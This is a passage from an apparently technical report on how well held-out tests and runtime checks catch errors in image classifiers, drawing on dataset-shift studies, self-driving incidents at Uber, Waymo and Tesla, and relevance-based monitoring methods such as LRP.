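The last bracket is the random variation from sampling the new test set. With 10,000 images, it should be at most about one point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain an 11-point drop. The first bracket covers overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to tune their networks. The later networks had gone through the most tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy if overfitting were the main cause, but they lost less than the earlier ones. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

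That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two sources of images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores. Small choices about which images to keep had changed the scores by ten points or more, even though the researchers were trying to copy the original dataset.

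For the van's engineers, this suggests that a held-out test is fairly good at showing which of two networks is better, but much worse at showing how often either will be wrong.

Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and an older ImageNet network both scored 76.2% on the original images, but on the rebuilt set CLIP scored 70.1% and the older network scored 64.3%. Broader training data helped, but CLIP's score still fell by six points. Larger drops still occur under harder conditions, as the 2026 experiments with runways in fog and photographs of the retina showed.

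### New places and later years

Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same, whereas *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets in which something changes as it would in use, such as the hospital, camera, country or year. One task is to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images. A standard network correctly classified about 93% of new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only about 70% of images from a hospital that had supplied none. The type of tissue was the same, but hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

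In another task, networks trained on older satellite images classified land use in images from later years. Average accuracy was about 53%, but it was about 32% in Africa, the worst region. As with the van's failures with cyclists at dusk, the overall score hid this regional failure.

If the van's company randomly divides images from one city into training and test sets, the two sets share the same streets, cameras and seasons. Setting aside whole cities or months for testing gives a more realistic estimate of performance, but it leaves the engineers less training data and tests only the kinds of change they thought to include.

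### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Networks with similar scores on the same test set can perform differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained copies of the same network on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The copies had almost identical held-out accuracy, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered photographs. The same thing happened with retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

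This happens because many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Suppose one copy of the van's network recognises cyclists mostly by their wheels and another mostly by their posture. Both work on the test images, where wheels and posture are visible together. On a route where parked cars hide the wheels, only the first copy fails. The engineers couldn't choose between the copies from their test scores, and which one they get depends on the seed.

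This is also a problem for per-output checks, because a detection rate measured on one copy may not hold for a retrained copy, even if both have the same accuracy.

### Sampling images from operation

One remedy is to test the network on images from operation. A fleet records plenty of them, but people have to label them, and most of the labels go to images that the network classified correctly. If the van records 10,000 images and the network misclassifies 100, a random sample of 200 contains two errors on average. So few errors give a poor estimate of the error rate and are even less useful for learning what goes wrong.

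In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) deliberately sample more of the inputs that are likely to produce errors, then correct the estimate for this bias. Suppose that the van's classifier has low confidence on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and that 80 of its 100 errors are among them. The engineers label 100 of the low-confidence images and 100 of the other 9,000. They can expect to find 8 errors in the first sample and 0.22 in the second, which together is about four times as many as in 200 images chosen at random. Scaling each sample's expected count up to the size of its group gives 80 + 20 = 100 errors, so the estimate is still right on average.

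Their method, DeepEST, does this one image at a time. It picks the first image at random. For each later image, it makes another random pick with probability 0.2, and otherwise uses a rule that favours suspicious images once the sample contains one. One version treats an image as suspicious if softmax confidence is below 0.7. Two others use the distance between the image's activations and those seen in training, and a fourth combines distance with confidence. The program knows the probability qₖ with which it picked each image, so it can estimate the error rate at step k as

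(errors already found + yₖ/qₖ) / N,

where N is the number of recorded images and yₖ is 1 if the new image turns out to be an error and 0 if not. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

Guerriero and colleagues ran each method 30 times with a budget of 200 labels. The table gives the average number of errors found.

| Data and network accuracy | Random sampling | DeepEST with confidence | DeepEST with confidence and distance |
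|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
| Handwritten digits, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

The version that uses confidence found the most errors every time. With only 200 of the 10,000 digits labeled, it found almost half of all the errors. But its accuracy estimates were less precise than those from random sampling on all five networks, and on the more accurate CIFAR-10 network its mean squared error was about seven times as large. This is probably because the rule seldom picks confident mistakes, so each one it does pick has to represent many others in the estimate. The combined version found fewer errors than the confidence version, and its estimates were better than those from random sampling on three networks and worse on two. Engineers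 therefore have to decide whether they mainly want to find errors or to measure how common errors are.

The "operational" images in these experiments were the standard test sets, so the results don't show how well the method works when conditions change, which is when its reliance on confidence would be most doubtful. Sampling also can't find errors in conditions the fleet hasn't yet met, and the labels arrive too late to help the van with its current image.

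### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her, and published its final report in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
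|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Based on the speed measured by radar |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| About 4 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
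| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. But each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It treated her as a new object with no history, although she had been walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

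A held-out test that scores one image at a time could easily miss this problem. "Bicycle" might count as a correct answer for a woman pushing a bicycle. The harm came from how the answers changed and how the rest of the software handled the changes. A check that compared successive outputs would have had about four seconds of changing answers to flag, but nobody can tell from one crash how often such a check would raise false alarms.

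When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because the system raised too many false alarms. The base-rate arithmetic in the first section has this practical consequence. If most alarms are false, engineers are tempted to make the system wait, which also delays the response to true alarms.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

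### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, some of the driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began to drive past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

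The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. It became dangerous, though it was unchanged, because another component had changed. This is a good reason for the strict rule that a test supports claims only about the version tested.

Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the company rolled out the release widely. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to file a recall covering 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

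The violations continued. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's count had reached 20 by early January (Campus Safety, 2026, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*) and 23 by the end of that month (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

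One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. In this report's terms, the car withheld its own answer and used a fallback, and the fallback was wrong. Any estimate of how much a per-output check improves safety has to include the fallback's error rate.

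In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is still open, to assess whether the fix was adequate. It noted that most of the incidents reported in its investigation took place after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

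### Tesla's monitor in poor visibility

The Tesla investigation is more directly relevant to runtime monitoring because it concerns a monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

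NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first phase in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

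The driving software and its monitor therefore failed together, as the two channels in the railway example did because both depended on the same light. A monitor that uses camera images to check whether the cameras have a clear view may be least reliable when it is most needed. Radar or another sensor might not be better overall, but glare would be less likely to disrupt it at the same time as the cameras.

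The findings also suggest that an alarm's timing matters, which detection rates and false alarm rates don't measure. At 60 miles per hour a car covers about 27 metres per second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake will travel more than 50 metres in that time. An alarm half a second before impact would count as a detection in a benchmark but would be nearly useless on the road. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks questions that would be sensible for any monitor. It requests several separate intervals, including the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and the time from detection to the driver's alert. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

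Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March 2026 it still did not know which cars had the update. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA asks in its July letter for tests of that technique too.

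The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA examines a suspected defect in more depth. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more recent incidents. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the analysis was still under way in October 2026 and describes a crash on 13 October in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

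### Good fleet figures and rare failures

None of these cases shows that automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers on average, and the best available figures for Waymo suggest that its cars are safer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study came from Waymo. Human crash rates are also hard to match exactly to the streets and hours in which robotaxis drive, but such mismatches alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. The 56.7 million miles studied are far short of the 275 million needed to support even a basic claim about deaths.

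These figures end in January 2025, seven months before the release that led to the school-bus recall, so they couldn't have revealed the fault. A longer record might not have revealed it either. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant only 2,000 a week, there would have been 14,000 encounters in the roughly seven weeks spanned by the 12 citations, and the success rate would have been above 99.9%, like the van's test score. But the fault appeared only when a car was waiting for a bus and the software calculated that the car was in the way, and in that situation the failure rate could have been far higher.

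Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Peña also said Waymo was confident of being safer than human drivers around school buses. The January incident gives this claim some support, because five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. But the robotaxis all run the same software, so a fault can appear across the whole fleet within days of a release, whereas human drivers don't all start ignoring school buses in the same month.

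Comparisons with a hypothetical human driver also need care. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, and the child had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, while a fully attentive human driver in Waymo's model would have hit the child at about 14. That may well be right about braking, but it doesn't establish whether an attentive driver would have been going 17 miles per hour there at all. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

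### What field records leave out

Crash reports count crashes but usually not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Nine crashes in poor visibility could be a high or a low number depending on how far cars drove with FSD engaged in glare, fog and dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of the miles had poor visibility. Crash records also can't be used to calculate the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor warned a driver in time and nothing happened, there would be no crash to report, so the records consist almost entirely of the monitor's failures and leave out its false alarms.

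Near misses enter the public record only if someone records them. Austin could count illegal passes because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. If the same cars had been equally careless around crossing guards, who don't carry cameras, there might be no public record of it. The company's own logs can fill some of these gaps, but they are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA about limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting.

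Even a well-documented failure may not show which component was at fault. In Waymo's next recall, filed in May, cars on faster roads might detect a flooded lane that they could not safely cross, and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In that case the perception system had worked correctly, and a check on its output would rightly have accepted it. The school-bus fault of 2025 lay in prediction and planning, and a person gave the wrong answer in January 2026. Only the Tesla cases clearly include a perception failure, and even there the regulator is asking about the driver alerts as well as the cameras. Counting all these incidents as errors that a per-output check could have caught would greatly overstate its benefit.

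The fallback can also cause an incident. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. A false alarm from a monitor, an error in the driving software or an action by the driver could cause such a stop. The public can't tell which it was, because Tesla redacted the reasons from the crash reports. When Land Line published *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents in the file on FSD in poor visibility were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

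## Checks built on layer-wise relevance

A check that uses only a network's confidence will miss its confident mistakes. A monitor can also use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which calculates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. Engineers could then compare how the van's network arrived at "cyclist" on this image with how it usually does. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, and researchers have since tried several ways of using these scores to judge a single output.

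### Dividing a score among the neurons

An ordinary neuron j multiplies the activation aᵢ of each neuron i in the layer below by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds the products. Each product zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. Neuron j then usually applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero.

LRP starts with the raw score of the class to be explained and works backwards. It divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions. In the form that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the basic rule is

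Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The shares that a neuron passes down always add up to its own relevance. If this holds in every layer, the relevances of the inputs add up to the score:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x).

This is the conservation property. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how it works. With inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2,

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1,

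output = 2h₁ + h₂ = 4 + 1 = 5.

The calculation then runs backwards:

1. The output has a relevance of 5. The first hidden unit contributed 4 and the second contributed 1, so they get relevances of 4 and 1.
2. Both inputs contributed 1 to the first hidden unit, so each gets half of its relevance, which is 2.
3. The inputs contributed −1 and 2 to the second hidden unit, which adds up to 1. They get −1 and 2 from it.
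4. In total, x₁ gets 2 − 1 = 1 and x₂ gets 2 + 2 = 4.

The relevances (1, 4) add up to 5. The first input has low relevance because it raised one hidden unit and lowered the other. In a network like this one, multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input gives the same numbers. The output rises by 1 for each unit of x₁ and by 2 for each unit of x₂, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4.

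Other ways of dividing the relevance also conserve it. The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions, so the second hidden unit passes all of its relevance to x₂. The result is (2, 3), which also adds up to 5.

Researchers use such variants partly because the basic rule is unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 10 and −9.9 to a third neuron with a relevance of 1, the total is only 0.1, and the basic rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the total away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 1, the two neurons get about 9.1 and −9.0. However, some relevance disappears at each step, so the inputs' relevances no longer add up to the whole score.

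The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. For neurons with positive inputs, it gives the basic rule when γ is zero and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Here z⁺ is the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ is the negative part. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, and larger values of both emphasize evidence against the output more. The table applies each rule to the small network. Where a neuron has no negative contributions, the alpha-beta rows use the positive-only rule.

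| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 0.93 | 3.22 | 4.15 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 3, β = 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The network and its output are the same in every row, but the relevance of x₁ ranges from 0 to 2. A threshold set with one rule is therefore meaningless with another. Conservation also can't show which row is right, and engineers need separate tests to check whether relevance scores reflect what a network depends on.

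The relevance of hidden neurons is often more useful for a check than the relevance of pixels. In an image network, a convolutional layer consists of feature maps, each a grid that shows where in the image a particular pattern occurs. Adding up or averaging the relevance over a grid gives one number for how much that pattern mattered, wherever it was in the image.

### The Clever Hans argument

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that did something similar with photographs of horses. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They measured average precision, which is how well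 a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without. The two scored almost the same, with 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

LRP assigned most of the relevance in the neural network to the horse and rider. In the Fisher vector classifier, it assigned most of the relevance to the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they directly test whether the answer depends on the tag.

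The held-out test could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags. Scores fell on the rebuilt test sets, which used new images from the same source, but that approach would have confirmed the good score here. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often share such accidental cues with the training data. One of their examples is a network that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays.

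People had to look at heatmaps to find the tag, an approach that doesn't scale to a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, groups similar ones and presents the groups to a person. It separated the horse photographs into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software had added to make the pictures square, a fault that manual inspection had missed.

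All this is a good reason to use relevance to audit a network before launch, but a weaker reason to use it to check each output. Most of the tagged photographs did show horses, so an alarm on them would count as a false alarm, even if engineers learned something important from it. The classifier also normally used the tag to recognise horses, so a monitor that learned typical relevance from the training data would have treated relevance on the tag as normal. It would have accepted "horse" for the Ferrari if the rest of the relevance looked ordinary too.

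Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images lacked it. The van's rare images of cyclists at dusk could be such a case.

### Auxiliary classifiers

The relevance-based check with the clearest results on wrong outputs doesn't run LRP in operation at all. Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020), in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors*, use it beforehand to choose which feature maps a set of small extra classifiers should read. The preparation has four steps:

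1. They choose two hidden layers in a trained network, fairly close to the output.
2. For each training image, they give the output for the correct class a relevance of 1 and all other outputs 0. They pass this back to the chosen layers with the alpha-beta rule, using α = 2 and β = 1.
3. They average the relevance of each feature map over all the images of a class. A map that responds to whiskers, for instance, would score highly for cats and dogs but not for trucks.
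4. For each class, they take the most relevant maps, 64 of them in one network, and train a linear classifier to decide from these maps alone whether an image shows that class.

In operation, the system takes the most probable class at each of the two layers as that layer's answer. If the two answers differ, the system returns no answer. If they agree and both probabilities exceed a threshold such as 0.9, the system returns the answer without running the rest of the network. If they agree but either probability does not exceed the threshold, the system runs the rest of the network and returns the answer only if the final output matches. The idea is that misclassified images tend to have less consistent representations from one layer to the next.

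The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 and two datasets with more classes. Errors and refusals are percentages of all test images. The share of refusals where the output was correct is calculated from the published rates. The last column gives the detection rate of softmax confidence at the same false alarm rate.

| Data and network | Errors without check | Errors with check | Refused | Refusals that hit correct outputs | Detection rate | Softmax detection rate |
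|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.88% | 4.48% | 9.09% | 62% | 44% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.76% | 3.16% | 8.07% | 67% | 44% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 25.62% | 13.73% | 17.67% | 32% | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 24.56% | 12.30% | 20.98% | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 43.15% | 16.46% | 42.26% | 37% | 62% | Not reported |

The system reduced errors from 7.88% to 4.48% of all images by refusing 9.09% of them, but about 62% of the refused outputs were correct. Among the outputs it accepted, the error rate was 4.9%. Softmax confidence would have lowered that rate to about 3.8% with the same false alarm rate and no extra classifiers, and it caught more errors in all four comparisons. The results also show the base-rate effect, since most refused outputs were correct on the two accurate CIFAR-10 networks but not on the weaker ones.

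Aketi and colleagues acknowledge that softmax confidence detects more errors, but say their method's advantage is that it saves computation. Because many images never pass through the later layers, the system needed between 6% and 33% fewer arithmetic operations than the plain network. This could matter on a small battery-powered robot, but the method seems a poor choice for a van that needs to catch as many errors as possible.

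It is also unclear how much of the result comes from relevance. A fair test would build the same classifiers on feature maps chosen at random, or on the most active ones. Aketi and colleagues report only, without figures, that a conventional classifier using all the maps was no better at detecting errors. The outcome also depends on several settings. Classifiers on layers just before the output mostly repeat the network's decisions and so catch few errors, while those on earlier layers give conflicting results too often. In one network, raising the number of maps per class from 64 to 128 cut the false alarm rate from 6.2% to 4.6% but also cut the detection rate by about five percentage points.

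The check did slightly better than softmax confidence on adversarial images, which an attacker has subtly altered to cause a mistake. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it caught 45% of them, while softmax confidence caught 41%. When the attacker knew about the extra classifiers and designed the images to fool them as well, the check's detection rate fell to 9%.

### Distance from typical relevance

A more direct approach is to calculate the relevance for each new output and measure how unusual it is. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) do this in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, using a method called prototypical concept-based explanations. Monitors that use attention maps in simulated driving work similarly.

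For every training image of a class, they run LRP back to a hidden layer and collect the relevance of each neuron, or of each feature map, in a vector ν. They scale the vector so that the absolute values add up to 1. The vectors of one class may form several clusters. Flamingos standing in water, for example, lead to different relevance from flamingos photographed close up. Dreyer and colleagues therefore describe each class k with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

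pᵏ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ).

The weights λᵢ add up to 1. The centre μᵢ of a cloud is a prototype, and its covariance matrix Σᵢ describes how the relevances vary around it and how they vary together. Written out for n neurons, each cloud has the density

N(ν; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−n/2) det(Σ)^(−1/2) exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)).

For a new image, the check calculates ν for the predicted class and uses log pᵏ(ν) as its score. A low score means the network reached its answer in an unusual way. Suppose wheels usually account for 40% of the relevance when the van's network reports a cyclist, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they account for only 10% on a new image, they are three standard deviations from the centre, and the score in a one-dimensional model with one cloud falls by 3²/2 = 4.5. With more dimensions, the check can also use the covariance matrix to detect unusual combinations.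 A low value for wheels may be normal when the rider's posture counts for more than usual, as it might if a parked car hides the bicycle.

Unlike softmax confidence, the difference ν − μ shows an engineer which features the network used more or less than usual. For one flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on red colour than in the prototype.

Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained three network designs on photographs of 200 bird species, then mixed in pictures of rooms, landscapes, textures and ordinary objects. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 and with 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives the mean AUROC. The energy score in the third row combines the raw class scores without forcing them to sum to one, so it falls when all of them are low.

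| Check | Bird species | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance with Gaussian mixture | 0.980 | 0.872 | 0.991 |
| Relevance with plain distance to the centre | 0.971 | 0.809 | 0.988 |
| Energy score | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.996 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.959 |

On birds, the relevance check clearly beat softmax confidence. The energy score's low average on birds comes mostly from one network design, on which it did worse than chance at recognising photographs of rooms and other scenes. Without that design, the relevance check still scored higher, 0.985 to 0.957. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the energy score was slightly better, and it needs no backward pass or stored clouds.

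All these figures measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not wrong outputs, so they can't be compared with the detection rates in the table of auxiliary classifiers. If a bird network mistakes one species of sparrow for another, the image still counts as familiar, and accepting it is scored as correct even though the network's answer is wrong.

Some cases in the study suggest why unusual relevance and wrong answers need not coincide. The score marked several correct ImageNet predictions as outliers, including an ostrich behind a fence and an ambulance in a very low-resolution picture. It also accepted a blurred image from outside the training data that a network had labelled "Windsor tie". Many training photographs of ties were blurred, so blur had become a normal reason for that answer. For the class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a Chinese watermark.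 A monitor based on this prototype would count the watermark as a sign of a reliable prediction, just as a monitor trained on the tagged horses would count the tag.

Confident mistakes could be a more general problem for checks based on LRP. If a bin at the roadside activates the features that the van's network uses for pedestrians, LRP will assign relevance to those features, and the result may look like the result for a real pedestrian. LRP explains the network's chosen class using the same weights and activations that produced it, so it provides no independent evidence of what is on the road.

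In another experiment, however, relevance worked better than activations. Dreyer and colleagues fitted the same kind of mixture to ImageNet animal classes and tried to recognise images of related species that they had left out. Averaged over layers, the AUROC for the three network designs was between 0.71 and 0.83 with epsilon-rule relevance, but only 0.54 to 0.58 with the neurons' highest activations. Part of this gain may arise because LRP begins at one class and passes through the weights for that class, so the relevance already carries information about the network's answer. A combination of the positive-only and epsilon rules, which researchers often prefer because it produces clearer heatmaps, gave a lower AUROC than the epsilon rule alone, at 0.66 to 0.73.

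The method also needs many examples per class, because, as Dreyer and colleagues warn, covariance estimates become unstable with few data points. The bird collection has about 30 training images per species, while a full covariance matrix for the 512 feature maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has more than 131,000 separate entries. For a rare class of road user, the plain distance to the centre might be the only practical option, but on CIFAR-10 it was less accurate than softmax confidence.

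### Attribution-based confidence

The two checks above depend on the training data, so they inherit whatever the network learned from it. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by testing each answer on altered copies of the same image. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a blank image to the real one. LRP scores could serve the same purpose.

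The check first calculates an attribution for every input feature. It then makes many copies of the image and changes some features in each, choosing those with high attribution more often. The network classifies the copies, and the confidence is the share that keep the original label:

confidence = (number of altered copies with the same label) / (number of altered copies).

If the van's network labels an image "pedestrian" and 83 of 100 altered copies get the same label, the confidence is 0.83. Changing random pixels would be much less informative, because most pixels hardly affect the label.

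The reasoning is that a sound answer usually rests on many features, while a fragile one may depend on a few. A poster about the project, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed the label of nearly 80% of images containing adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause a network to misclassify whatever is near them. The same reasoning might apply to the horse classifier, because its answer depended on a small tag. If so, this check could flag a shortcut that had become typical of its class, which a comparison with typical relevance would miss.

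The check needs no training data or calibration set, so engineers could apply it to a network bought from a supplier. Jha and colleagues report that the confidence was low on unfamiliar and adversarial images, where the network's accuracy was also low. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list the check among the confidence measures in their templates for safety arguments, which they wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

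However, neither group of images is a good substitute for ordinary mistakes. A pedestrian far down the road may cover only a few hundred pixels, and changing those pixels removes the only evidence for a correct answer. The confidence would then be low where an early warning matters most. A mistake based on the whole scene, such as mistaking a wet road for a clear one, could persist after almost any small change. Classifying the copies also takes time. For a camera that delivers ten images a second, a hundred copies of each image would mean a thousand extra classifications a second.

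### Transformers and language models

The basic LRP rule doesn't fit transformers well, and many recent vision networks and nearly all language models are transformers. Their attention layers use the input to calculate how strongly each part of it should draw on the others, then multiply these strengths by the information passed between the parts. Both factors depend on the input, so the rule has no fixed weights for dividing the relevance.

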